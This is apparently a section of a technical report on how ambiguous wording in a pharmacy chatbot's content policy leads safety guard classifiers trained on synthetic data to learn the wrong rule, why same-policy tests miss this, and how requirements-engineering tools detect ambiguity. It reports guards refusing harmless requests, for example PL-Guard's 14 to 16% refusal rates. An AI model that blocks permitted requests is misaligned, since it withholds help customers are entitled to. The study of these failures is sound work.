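A labeller's mistakes can only affect how the guard classifies messages that appear in the training data in some form. Generators tend to write typical examples and agreement filters remove disputed ones, so the disputed messages may be missing from the data.

Suppose filtering has removed every example with a health-advice score between 0.4 and 0.8. A guard that blocks above 0.5 and a guard that blocks above 0.7 both fit the remaining examples perfectly, but they disagree about 4,000 of the pharmacy's 100,000 messages. If the manager's cut-off is 0.6, the first guard wrongly blocks 2,000 messages and the second misses 2,000 that it should block.

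The same can happen with "unless". If all the health advice in the data is unrequested and labelled "block", the guard could learn to block all health advice or only unrequested advice. Both rules fit the labels equally well, so what the guard does with the cough-syrup question depends on the base model's earlier training, and perhaps on chance details such as the order of the examples.

Models that perform about equally well overall can disagree on individual cases, which machine-learning researchers call predictive multiplicity. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured it in classifiers of toxic text in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They trained the same model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a leading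 public classifier. They repeated the experiment with a second model and dataset, keeping 16 of 20 versions.

| | First model (35 versions) | Second model (16 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues overstate the problem when they compare the 34.2% of texts with conflicting verdicts to court cases that a judge decides by flipping a coin. One version that disagrees with the rest is enough to put a text in this group, so the figure grows with the number of versions. Within the group, two versions disagreed about 24% of the time on average, which is roughly what an 86-to-14 split in verdicts would produce. An even split would produce about 50%. The lower figures are more useful to an operator who trains one guard, because they estimate how many verdicts would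 change if the operator trained it again.

Even those figures are probably too high for ordinary traffic, because most of a pharmacy's messages are much easier to classify than the test data. The researchers deliberately chose difficult data, including a lot of implied hostility, and the public classifier they used as a reference was only 58% to 83% accurate on it.

The versions disagreed more about texts on which human annotators had also disagreed, although their training included no information about that disagreement. This is expected if chance has the most influence on contested cases. But the versions also disagreed about some texts on which every annotator agreed, so an operator can't assume a text is contested just because two versions of a guard treat it differently.

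*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that higher-capacity medical classifiers disagreed less because they were more accurate. Combining several models and letting them abstain helped further. But neither remedy identifies which reading of a policy the operator intended.

Once the pharmacy deploys one version, the effect of the random seed is fixed for its customers. The guard will give the same answer to the same question every time, and nobody will see what another version would have done.

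### Evidence from subjective tasks

Subjective tasks provide indirect evidence of what happens when a category has no sharp definition. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) compared ten tasks that crowd workers had ranked by subjectivity. GPT-3.5 wrote 3,000 training examples for each label. On the four most objective tasks, such as identifying spam or the topic of a news story, classifiers trained on this data were about 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate than ones trained on real data. On the six most subjective tasks, which included detecting humour and sarcasm, they were an average of 24 points less accurate.

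Showing the generator some real examples usually reduced the loss. With those examples, synthetic data worked better than real data for detecting irony in tweets. This suggests that the loss arose partly because GPT-3.5 didn't know what the texts looked like, and stronger generators may not have this problem. Lack of knowledge may also explain the poor results on financial news, where accuracy was low even on examples that people agreed about. The losses therefore can't all be due to unclear categories.

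In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) avoided unrealistic text by having models label real text. They trained small classifiers on labels from two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, and others on human labels. With the larger version's labels instead of human ones, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 93.0% on film reviews, but from 83.6% to 71.5% on a subtler task, classifying the political stance of statements in party manifestos.

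Lu and Smith observed that as the training set grew, performance stopped improving earlier with model-written labels than with human ones. They explain this with a formula much like the one for the pharmacy. It separates the distance between the model's labels and the true ones from the distance between the classifier and the labels it learned from. More data shrinks only the second distance.

The classifiers also became less stable. On the manifestos, 82% of predictions stayed the same across five training runs with human labels, but only 30% did with labels from the larger Qwen model. Labels from the smaller Qwen model produced classifiers that were less accurate than those trained on the larger model's labels but more stable, with 50% of predictions unchanged. An operator who upgrades the labeller can't assume that the guard will become more predictable.

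On the manifestos, replacing Qwen's least confident labels with human ones left accuracy at 71.1%. Replacing the labels that changed when Qwen's prompt contained different examples raised it to 81.6%. Sensitivity to the prompt was evidently a better guide to Qwen's mistakes than low confidence was. But neither method would catch a misreading that the labeller makes with high confidence under every prompt.

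These models were small by current standards, and Lu and Smith expect the problem to shrink as models get better at predicting the labels people would give. That improvement helps a guard only if the policy, or something else available to the model, conveys what the operator meant.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary only a policy's ambiguity, train a guard on the data generated from each version, and test the guards against the intended reading.

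There is evidence for both steps of the process. For the first, from wording to labels, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) found that a model's labels matched experts' labels less closely when it followed existing guidelines than when it followed guidelines that researchers had refined over several rounds. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) attributes some of human annotators' systematic mistakes to ambiguous guidelines, though it didn't test clearer ones.

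Mazza and Levi trained a far more accurate guard when they used debate to check its training examples. They used the same policy with and without debate, so the result shows that wrong labels damage a guard, but not how many of the wrong labels came from ambiguous wording.

*PL-Guard* (2026) comes closest to connecting ambiguity in a policy with error in a guard. It turned safety policies of different lengths into logical rules and applied them to each request. Moving from a minimal policy to a detailed one reduced the share of harmless requests refused from 16.4% to 14.4%, and the share of unsafe requests answered from 2.0% to 0.5%. An even more detailed policy brought no further improvement. However, the underlying models stayed the same throughout, and the policies differed in coverage as well as clarity. A longer policy is also not necessarily clearer, since a badly placed "unless" can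 make it ambiguous.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built a guard that reads the policy at run time. They warn that a vague rule, such as one against "offensive content about protected groups", lets a model score well in training by relying on common cultural ideas of what is offensive, without learning from the wording. To prevent this, they used only policies that produced nearly the same labels after rewording. This precaution is plausible, but testing their argument would require training a second model on the vague versions.

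The missing experiment could be run with existing technology. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) describes a pipeline in which the generator reviews its own labels and then rewrites the policy to make it clearer. Researchers could train guards on data generated before and after such a rewrite and have the policy's author label the contested test messages. They would need to train several guards on each dataset, because otherwise they could mistake differences between random seeds, like those Gomez and colleagues measured, for an effect of the wording.

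## Why tests built from the same policy miss the error

An operator normally tests a guard on examples it did not see in training. If the same generator wrote those examples from the same policy, their labels probably follow the same reading of the policy as the training labels. The test then measures how well the guard learned that reading, so the guard can score 99% even when the reading differs from what the operator meant.

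### A test that shares the misreading

Such a test measures only e, the guard's error against the training reading, and not D, the share of messages on which that reading differs from the intended one. When e is 1% and D is 6%, as before, the pharmacy's guard scores 99% on the test but is between 93% and 95% accurate under the manager's reading.

The test can also favour the wrong guard. Suppose the pharmacy compares this guard with another that follows the manager's reading perfectly. The second guard disagrees with 6% of the test labels, so it scores 94%, less than the first. An engineer who corrected the first guard's treatment of "unless" would see its score fall, and might undo the correction.

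These figures apply when contested messages are as common in the test as in real traffic. If filtering has removed them, both guards score about 99% or 100%, and the test doesn't show the difference between them.

Chua and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.99 for their off-topic guard on held-out synthetic data. This shows that the guard learned GPT-4o's standard of relevance, but not whether an operator would apply the same standard. Their test data from other companies' models is slightly better evidence, because those models might have applied a different one.

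Human review of the labels helps only if the reviewer knows what the operator meant, or at least reads the policy differently from the model. A reviewer who sees the cough-syrup question labelled "block" next to a policy that bans health advice has little reason to object.

### Two sets of scores for the same guard

Mazza and Levi tested their guards on both synthetic and human-labelled examples. They made the synthetic tests in much the same way as the training data, but from new starting examples, and a human annotator verified every example. The table shows the accuracy of their fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, with the number of test examples in brackets.

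| Task | Human-labelled test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.89 (200) | 0.99 (123) |
| Privacy | 0.87 (112) | 0.98 (117) |
| Plan checking | 0.93 (164) | 0.98 (124) |
| Repetition | 0.96 (158) | 0.93 (114) |

On health advice, the guard made about 22 mistakes on the human-labelled test and about one on the synthetic test. The gaps for health advice and privacy are too large to be chance, while the gap for plan checking is borderline. On repetition, the guard did worse on the synthetic test, but that difference could easily be chance.

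Before it was trained on any of this data, GPT-4.1-nano already had similar gaps between its scores on the synthetic and human-labelled tests. On health advice it scored 0.91 on the synthetic test and 0.80 on the human-labelled one, and on privacy it scored 0.85 and 0.70. All ten models that Mazza and Levi compared did worse on the human-labelled versions of these two tests. Training therefore can't be the main cause of the gap, and the gap doesn't show that the guard learned a misreading that the synthetic tests share. Either the human-labelled examples are harder or their labels follow a different standard.

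GPT-5-mini, which generated the training data, may have applied a different standard for health advice than the human labelers did. It agreed with 94% of the synthetic labels but only 73% of the human ones. However, the small guard trained on its output agreed with 89% of the human labels, so the guard can't simply have copied GPT-5-mini's standard.

There are several other possible causes:

- **Different inputs.** The human-labelled health test reuses texts from an existing dataset, while a model wrote the synthetic ones.
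- **Different guidelines.** The people who labelled that dataset were not working from the rule that Mazza and Levi gave their generator.
- **Annotator error.** For plan checking, Mazza and Levi took plans that all lacked a required closing tag, added the tag and counted 82 of the repaired plans as valid. Any plan with a second, unnoticed fault would have the wrong label.

A guard can get similar scores on the two tests and still have learned the wrong reading of a rule. The repetition rule applies when a user "repeats or rephrases the same message 3 times", which could mean three messages in total or three after the first. Only 34 of the 158 human-labelled dialogues came from the original benchmark, and Mazza and Levi added the rest. If their annotators and generator used the same count, the guard would do well on both tests even if whoever wrote the rule meant the other one.

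### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

To explain the 22 mistakes on health advice, somebody would have to check why the label and the guard disagree on each one. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators. Operational failures, where an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out badly, call for better instructions and quality control. Policy ambiguity, where the wording leaves room for interpretation, calls for a clearer policy. Value pluralism, where people hold different views about what is harmful, calls for a discussion about whose views should count. A majority vote doesn't show which of these remedies is needed.

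Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each annotator's rules from the labels. They had GPT-4o list safety-related words and phrases in a public dataset, and reduced these to 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software recorded which concepts each text contained, without judging whether they were harmful. The researchers then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version produces rules of the form "unsafe if it contains A and B, or C and D", which can be compared to see where two annotators differ.

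The method worked in a controlled test. The researchers told GPT-4o to label texts as two different annotators, one who considered weapons safe and one who considered drugs safe. All the features unique to the first annotator's model concerned drugs, and all those unique to the second's concerned weapons.

The method is less precise with ordinary annotators. The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of over 80%, but the fitted models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels from the five language models used as annotators. In one of the datasets, any two of these annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of the texts. The fitted models were wrong at least about as often as the annotators disagreed, so some differences between two sets of rules may come from the fitting. As a further check, the researchers edited texts to remove the concepts that, according to a fitted model, had led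 to the annotator's label. The annotator's new label matched the fitted model's prediction for most of the edited texts.

They then applied the method to DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. By comparing each person's rules with rules fitted to labels from safety experts, they found examples of operational failure and policy ambiguity. By comparing the rules of demographic groups with each other, they found examples of value pluralism:

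- **Operational failure.** Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply.
- **Policy ambiguity.** Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.
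- **Value pluralism.** In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group labelled this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

The last example could just as well be a disagreement about what counts as medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and pluralism overlap, because making a policy clearer often means choosing between values. They also say their method shows who disagrees about what, but not why. Someone still has to read the conversations to sort the disagreements by cause.

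The pharmacy could use the same method to compare its labeller with its manager, but it would have to choose the concepts carefully. The fitted rules can only make a text less safe, so they can't directly express an exception such as "unless they ask for it". The disagreement would show up only if the concepts included one like "the chatbot gives advice that nobody requested".

### Who is right when a model disputes a label

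The comparison of individual DICES raters uses the experts' labels as its reference, but those labels can be wrong too. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) used a guard that reads a policy at run time to look for errors in the labels of existing safety benchmarks. In this guard, one agent argues that a chatbot's reply breaks the policy, another defends the reply, and a judge decides. The agents must base their arguments on passages from the policy.

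When CourtGuard's verdict differed from a benchmark's label, three people reviewed the case and changed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They reversed 14.67% of the labels in the sample from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and chatbot answers, and 14.44% of those in the sample from ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots.

Some of the corrections are convincing. A reply explaining how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs was originally labelled "safe", and a description of foxglove that mentioned its medical use and toxicity was originally labelled "unsafe".

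Other corrections are doubtful. In one case, a user asked how to find "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart, in Los Angeles. The reply suggested contacting the police, the vehicle-licensing authority and local scrapyards. The reviewers changed its label to "unsafe", reasoning that it would enable theft. The policy defines "enabling" a crime as giving information beyond common knowledge. Advice to call the police doesn't seem to do that, so the original label looks better.

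Many of the reversals aren't corrections, because the original annotators were answering a different question. ToxicChat's labels partly concern what the user wrote, and some conversations are missing the chatbot's reply. A hostile message can be correctly labelled toxic even when there is no reply that could break a policy. Suleymanov and colleagues accept that a reversal doesn't prove the benchmark wrong, although elsewhere they call the original labels incorrect.

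The audit was also biased towards CourtGuard. The reviewers knew its verdict and had read its argument, and they reviewed only cases where it disagreed with the benchmark. If CourtGuard and the original annotators made the same mistake, the reviewers never saw the case. Because labels could change only to agree with CourtGuard, the audit could not lower its measured accuracy. The accuracy of its best version across all the benchmarks rose from 85.5% to 90.7%.

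The accuracy of WildGuard, an existing guard that had no part in the audit, also rose, from 84.0% to 87.9%. This suggests that many of the reversals weren't peculiar to CourtGuard, but it doesn't prove they were right, since different models often make the same mistakes.

People can disagree about labels even when they use the same policy. In a separate part of the study, three people labelled replies to jailbreak attempts under a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. All three agreed on an average of 87.7% of the replies, but on only 64% for one type of attack.

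When a model and a dataset give opposite verdicts based on the same policy, quoting the policy may not show which is right. If both interpretations are reasonable, the answer depends on what the policy's owner meant. The owner is MLCommons for the MLCommons policy and the manager for the pharmacy's, and the manager can simply be asked.

### When both verdicts are acceptable

The manager might also say that either verdict would be fine. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses the term "task indeterminacy" for tests in which some items have more than one correct response. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when evaluators still make people choose one answer for such items.

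They compare two ways of collecting ratings. In a forced choice, each rater picks one option. In a "response set", each rater marks every option that seems reasonable. The two are connected by

O = F E θ

where θ gives the share of raters who, on careful reflection, would accept each set of options. E accounts for lapses of attention, F describes how raters pick one option when they accept several, and O is the distribution of forced choices that the evaluator sees.

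Suppose the pharmacy shows the cough-syrup question to a group of staff who make no careless mistakes. Of these, 20% would accept only "block", 20% only "allow" and 60% either. If they must choose one, and nine in ten of those who accept either choose "block" to be safe, 74% of the group chooses "block". A guard that allows the question is then marked wrong, although 80% of the staff consider its verdict reasonable.

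The validation method can change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of whether a text was toxic. The judge they selected using the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected when allowing for several acceptable answers. One reason is that people and models tend to choose differently when forced to pick between two answers they find acceptable.

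Evaluators who have collected only forced choices can't easily undo the problem, because they would have to estimate F. Offering an "either" option from the start is simpler. The pharmacy should still find out why its staff choose "either", because they could mean that either answer is fine or that they don't know what the policy means.

### A test that could expose a misreading

A test can reveal a misreading only if it includes messages that the competing readings label differently and someone who knows what the operator meant labels them. The following design is a proposal based on the problems above, and no published study appears to have tested it as a whole.

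The pharmacy would first collect contested cases, for example by comparing how several readers apply the policy. Pairs of exchanges that differ in one detail are especially useful. In one, a customer asks whether cough syrup can be taken with ibuprofen and the chatbot answers. In the other, the chatbot gives the same advice to a customer who asked only about a delivery. If the guard gives both exchanges the same label and the manager doesn't, the error probably comes from the word "unless" in the policy. For a vague term such as "health advice", the pharmacy could use a series of messages ranging from hot-water bottles to prescription doses, and compare where the manager and the guard each set the boundary. The pharmacy shouldn't choose cases by looking for the guard's mistakes, since that would repeat the selection problem in CourtGuard's audit.

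The manager would then label the cases without seeing the guard's verdict, the generator's label or any model's reasoning, because people readily accept interpretations suggested to them. Liu and colleagues' workers often accepted even decoy meanings. The manager should be able to answer "allow", "block", "either" or "not decided". If a second person with authority over the policy labels the same cases independently, any disagreement shows that the pharmacy hasn't settled on a reading. Repeating a few cases a week later would help catch careless answers.

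Results for contested cases should be reported separately. Suppose a test contains 1,000 messages from real traffic, and 60 of them are requests for health advice that the manager would allow. The guard blocks all 60 and makes mistakes on 1% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 93%, which might seem good enough for launch. Separate results would show that its accuracy is 99% on the other messages and zero on the requests for health advice.

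Detecting a misreading of "unless" takes few examples. If the guard normally got 5% of such requests wrong, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of five or more mistakes in ten requests would be less than one in 10,000. Locating the cut-off for a vague term takes more examples, because the guard and the manager will agree at both ends of the series.

If the guard fails, the pharmacy could give the same cases and the written policy to a model that has not been trained on the synthetic data. If that model also disagrees with the manager, the wording is the first thing to check. If it agrees with the manager, the wording allows the intended reading, and the fault is more likely in the generated examples or the training. Once engineers have used the cases to make corrections, they need new cases for the next test, because the old ones are no longer independent of the guard.

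## Detecting ambiguity in the wording of a policy

An operator can check the text of a policy for ambiguity before generating any data. Requirements engineers have several methods for this, from checklists for human readers to software that searches for suspicious words. Recall measures the share of real problems that a method finds, and precision measures the share of its alarms that point to real problems.

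### Reading with a checklist

Some review checklists contain only one question about ambiguity, which is whether the requirement is ambiguous. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, object that this is little help, because people who miss an ambiguity don't know there is anything to look for. Their own checklist asks about specific types:

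- **Related meanings.** Could a word have several related meanings in this setting?
- **Systematic double meanings.** Could a word refer to a whole class or to one member of it, to a process or its result, or to a passing state or a lasting one? "The alarm is turned off" could mean that the current alarm stops, or that the system will raise no more alarms.
- **References.** Could a pronoun, a phrase like "the roads" or an "if not" point to more than one thing?
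- **Links between sentences.** Could a word like "after" or "last" refer to several events described elsewhere?
- **Subject knowledge.** Could somebody who knows the field read the requirement in more than one way?

Ambiguities that depend on knowledge of the project or its subject were by far the most common. In one document, reviewers reported 54 of these and only 4 that came from the language alone. For example, one requirement said that pumps must shut off if the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies constantly, so this could refer to the mean, the median, the root mean square or the minimum over those four seconds. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the alternatives. Under that reading, if the tank had large, fast waves, the water could get dangerously high without triggering the shut-off.

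A checklist works well for ambiguities within a single sentence but less well for those that arise between sentences. To find these, Kamsties and colleagues have an inspector record which other requirements each requirement overlaps with, conflicts with, adds detail to, depends on or limits. If the inspector can't tell which requirement is meant or what the relation is, the text is ambiguous. In a specification for a nuclear power plant, one rule let the operator override the system by pressing a "Block" button, and another permitted a "manual block" only at low pressure. Recording how the two rules were related showed that the second might restrict pressing the button, the blocked state that follows, or both.

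In experiments with students, teams of three who spent a total of 4.5 hours found 18% of the ambiguities with the general technique. A version tailored to the type of system took one to three days to prepare and raised this to 25%. Students who wrote a formal model of the same document reported only 9%. Specific questions therefore help a lot, but even the best teams missed three quarters of the ambiguities. Kamsties and colleagues consider this acceptable because readers interpret most ambiguities correctly. An operator has less reason to accept it, because a generator that misinterprets one sentence can repeat the mistake in thousands of examples.

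### Word lists, patterns and smells

Software can search a document for wording that often causes ambiguity. The simplest tools use lists of words and phrases. QuARS has 446 vague terms, such as "appropriate" and "as much as possible". SREE has ten lists, including pronouns, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and weak verbs such as "could" and "should". It also has a list of 11,287 plural nouns, because a statement about "printers" may apply to each printer or to all of them together. SREE only matches words, because its designers wanted it to miss nothing of the kinds it covers and analysing grammar could introduce mistakes.

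Other tools look for grammatical patterns. They first label each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and group the words into phrases. They can then find every pronoun that follows two or more noun phrases, or every adjective that comes before two nouns joined by "and", where the adjective may describe one noun or both.

Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid Requirements Checks with Requirements Smells*, combined both techniques. They borrowed the idea of a "smell" from programming, where it means a symptom of poor quality that may or may not turn out to be a fault. Their eight smells come from an international standard for requirements:

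- ambiguous adverbs and adjectives
- vague pronouns
- subjective language ("user friendly")
- comparatives
- superlatives
- negative statements
- terms that nobody can verify ("sufficient")
- loopholes ("as far as possible")

The software checked 336 requirements and 53 use cases (descriptions of how somebody will use a system) from the car manufacturer Daimler and the chemical company Wacker. It took less than a minute and a half and produced 356 findings, including 148 vague pronouns and 76 negative statements.

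The researchers discussed 40 findings with an expert from each company's projects. In 22 cases, the expert saw a defect or a possible one, or wanted somebody to review the text or add missing information. In the other 18, the expert mostly thought that the wording was fine, that specialists would understand it or that another document would supply the detail. The researchers chose the 40 findings by hand and tried to leave out false alarms, so these figures don't measure precision.

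The experts disagreed with the standard about negative statements. The standard discourages them because they leave out what should happen instead. For example, "One's own user cannot be deleted" doesn't specify how the system should respond when somebody tries. But some rules, such as those that prevent access, are hard to express any other way. A guard's policy consists largely of prohibitions, so checking for this smell would flag much of it. Asking what should happen instead is still useful, because the pharmacy's manager may want the chatbot to refer a customer to a pharmacist rather than only refuse to answer.

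### One document, two verdicts

In *Detecting Requirements Defects with NLP Patterns*, Ferrari, Gori and colleagues compared automatic detection with the judgement of engineers at a railway signalling company. An engineer there wrote patterns for ten kinds of defect, including vague terms, ambiguous pronouns, passive verbs and conditions with an "if" but no "else". On a first set of 241 requirements, which the same engineer had annotated, the patterns found 88% of the defective requirements with a precision of 64%.

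They then tried the patterns on 1,866 requirements that a second engineer had reviewed before the study began. Recall was similar, at 85%, but precision fell to 5.8%, because the engineer had rejected only 76 of the 1,308 requirements that the patterns flagged. The recall is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging the same number at random would have found about 70% of the rejected requirements.

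Two engineers, including the one who had written the patterns, reviewed the flagged requirements again and judged 1,012 of the 1,308 to be defective, which raised precision to 77%. About 5% of the document was defective by the first reviewer's standard, but at least 54% was by the new one.

The first reviewer explained part of the difference. He knew the project well enough to work out or tolerate unclear sentences, and he had rejected only requirements with serious conceptual faults. The other two judged the language without knowing the project, much as a generator reads the pharmacy's policy, so the stricter count is more relevant to an operator. That count is probably too high, though, because the engineers looked only at text the software had highlighted, and a passage counted as defective if either of them objected.

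Many of the false alarms followed regular patterns:

- The company began many requirements with "It shall be possible", where "it" refers to nothing.
- "Light" is vague as an adjective but not when it means a lamp, and "near" is harmless in the railway term "near miss".
- A vague word was sometimes followed by a precise limit, as in a "short stretch (maximum 3 meters)".
- A passive verb left out who does something when the answer was obvious or irrelevant.

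Ferrari and colleagues wrote further patterns that removed 91 false alarms and raised precision to 83%. They tested the new patterns on the same requirements they had based them on, so the gain might be smaller on another document.

The patterns missed problems that depend on meaning. One requirement, for example, gave two colours for the brake symbol when the brake is not active. Another required the system to make its status available without specifying an interface. The patterns also missed ten vague passages in the first set of requirements because QuARS's word list didn't contain "some".

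SREE found 97% of the requirements that the first reviewer had rejected, but it flagged about 85% of the document. Some of its successes were accidental. For example, it flagged one rejected requirement because of the plural "trains", while the reviewer had objected to "without restriction". The engineers checked a sample of alarms from the SREE terms that their own patterns didn't cover, and an average of 11% per list were real defects. They still found some of the lists worthwhile, because words like "below" often led them to a reference to something that wasn't there, and false alarms of this kind were easy to dismiss.

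### Predicting which ambiguities people misread

Most of these tools flag any wording that could have two meanings, even if everyone would understand it the same way. Researchers call an ambiguity nocuous if readers interpret it differently, and innocuous if they don't. Chantree and colleagues used this distinction in 2006 to build a tool for phrases containing "and" or "or", such as "architectural components and connectors", where the connectors may or may not be architectural. They collected people's interpretations and developed rules to predict which phrases readers would interpret differently.

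In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) asked 38 computing professionals what 200 pronouns from 11 requirements documents referred to, collecting at least 13 answers per pronoun. In one sentence about software called GRASS and "its" ability to use certain data, 12 out of 13 people thought "its" meant GRASS. Answers split seven to six on "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", where "it" could be the schema or the behaviour.

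Whether an ambiguity counts as nocuous depends on how much disagreement one accepts. Let c be the share of readers who chose the most popular answer, and τ a threshold between 0.5 and 1. The ambiguity is innocuous if c > τ and nocuous otherwise. With τ at 0.8, the pronoun in the GRASS sentence is innocuous, because 12 of the 13 readers (92%) chose the same answer. A project where mistakes are dangerous can set τ higher.

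The researchers trained a classifier to predict readers' choices from 17 features of the text. These included whether the pronoun and the noun agree in number, how far apart they are, and how often the noun appears with the same verb in a large collection of English texts. The classifier rated each possible answer as likely, questionable or unlikely, and the system used these ratings to decide whether the pronoun was nocuous. The researchers tuned the system to miss as few nocuous pronouns as possible.

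| Threshold τ | Share of pronouns that were nocuous | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 95% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 98% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 62.5% | 98% | 67% |

A tool that flagged every pronoun would have a precision equal to the share of pronouns that are nocuous, and at the higher thresholds the system improves on that only slightly. At 0.8, it flagged roughly 167 of the 200 pronouns, so a reviewer could skip only about 33. At 0.5, where a pronoun is nocuous only if no answer gets a majority, the reviewer could skip about 121 and would miss only one nocuous case. The system is therefore most useful for finding the worst pronouns first.

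The participants saw only one or two sentences at a time, which probably increased disagreement. In one case, seven of 13 couldn't decide what "it" meant, although the heading of the original paragraph might have made the meaning clear.

The definition also has a gap for an operator, because it compares readers' interpretations with each other and not with what the writer meant. If all 13 readers think "they" means customers but the manager meant children, the ambiguity counts as innocuous, and the guard will still learn the wrong rule.

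### Whether flagged wording does harm

A tool can accurately detect defects in wording that have little effect. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have published far more tools for detecting defects than tests of the defects' effects. In an earlier review, they found that only 18% of publications had measured these effects.

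The researchers asked 25 people from industry and universities to turn each of four requirements into a diagram of the things it mentioned and the connections between them. One requirement had no planted defect, one used the passive voice, one contained an ambiguous pronoun and one had both defects. The researchers counted what was missing or wrong in each diagram. They then built a statistical model of the results that accounted for experience and other differences between participants, and used it to simulate how often each defect would lead to more or fewer mistakes than a requirement without one.

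Ambiguous pronouns led to more wrong connections in 44.6% of the simulated comparisons and to fewer in only 5.2%. The passive voice made almost no difference to wrong connections, with more in 11.5% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. But it made people somewhat more likely to leave a connection out, with more omissions in 45% of comparisons and fewer in 25%.

The experiment is small, and each type of defect seems to have appeared in only one requirement, so some of the difference may come from the particular sentences. But the result for the passive voice agrees with an earlier study, described by Frattini and colleagues, in which experts considered most passive requirements unproblematic because the context showed who was supposed to act. Passive verbs were still the most common finding in the railway study, where they accounted for more than a third of the patterns' alarms. An operator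 who worked through such a list in order could spend most of the time on the least harmful wording.

Ribeiro and Berry found no expensive damage from ambiguities that remained after review, but their engineers had discussed the requirements. Frattini and colleagues' participants had only the text, as a generator does, so that study is a closer comparison. A wrong connection in a diagram also resembles a labeller's mistake about what "they" refers to. But a labeller is a language model and may not make the same mistakes as people.

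### Detectors built on language models

Language models can look for ambiguities that don't involve any particular word. Nair and Anish, whose example of "real-time" statistics showed how background knowledge affects interpretation, built a detector for this kind of ambiguity. It works in four steps:

1. A model lists the terms in a requirement that readers might understand differently, and writes a clarifying question about each.
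2. The system looks for the answers in the rest of the document. If it finds them, the requirement passes.
3. Otherwise, it looks for answers in three collections of Wikipedia articles. The narrowest stands for a novice's knowledge, and the broader ones for an intermediate reader's and an expert's.
4. If the answers differ enough in meaning, the system flags the requirement.

The model then suggests a clearer version based on the expert collection, and an analyst has to approve it. In a test on two requirements documents, GPT-4o-mini was the best of four models at detection, with an average recall of 0.75. All four were small and already old in 2026, so newer models may do better.

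The second step deals with a weakness of word lists, which flag vague words even when the document defines them elsewhere. The third step suits technical requirements better than a shop's policy. Wikipedia can show that novices and experts understand a technical term differently, but not what a particular manager wants. If all three collections gave the same general definition of "health advice", the phrase would pass, even if the pharmacy meant something narrower. An operator could keep the first two steps and, in place of the third, send the unanswered questions to the manager.

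### Two methods on the pharmacy's policy

The pharmacy's policy shows what these methods catch. It reads:

> The assistant must not give health advice or recommend products that could harm children unless they ask for it. It should always help customers use what they bought safely.

The railway patterns flag all four pronouns. Two of these alarms are useful, because the first sentence doesn't make clear who "they" are or what "it" means. The other two are false alarms, since the assistant is obviously the one who helps and the customers are the ones who bought something. The patterns also flag "safely", as they do most adverbs ending in "-ly". This alarm is useful too, because the two readers of the cough-syrup question disagreed about whether safe use includes mixing medicines.

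SREE's lists add "or", "could" and "should". "Should" matters here because, as Femmer and colleagues point out, it is not binding in contracts, whereas "shall" is. A labeller that applies this convention could rank the ban, which uses "must", above the duty to help, which uses "should". If it also read "unless" narrowly, it would block the cough-syrup question. The manager may have chosen the two words without thinking about the difference.

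The plural list flags "products" and "customers" but misses "children", the plural that matters most here, because it contains only nouns ending in "s".

The inspector can divide the policy into four rules: no health advice (R1), no recommending products that could harm children (R2), an exception if they ask (R3), and a duty to help customers use their purchases safely (R4). The table of relations has to list which rules R3 limits, but this could be R2 alone or both R1 and R2. It is also unclear whether R4 conflicts with R1 or is an exception to it.

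The checklist also identifies a problem that the software doesn't. "Ask" could describe a passing state or a lasting one. If a customer asks one question about cough syrup, it is unclear whether the chatbot may give health advice only in its next reply or for the rest of the conversation.

| Problem in the policy | Word lists and patterns | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| How far "unless" reaches | only the nearby "or" | found with the table of relations |
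| Who "they" are, what "it" is | found, with two false alarms | found with the checklist |
| "Children": young people, or sons and daughters | missed | found with the checklist |
| "Harm children": any child, or children in general | missed | found with the checklist |
| "Could harm" | found through "could" | no question about vagueness |
| "Health advice" | missed | found only if the inspector questions an ordinary phrase |
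| No age limit | missed | no question about missing facts |
| The ban against the duty to help | only the word "should" | found with the table of relations |

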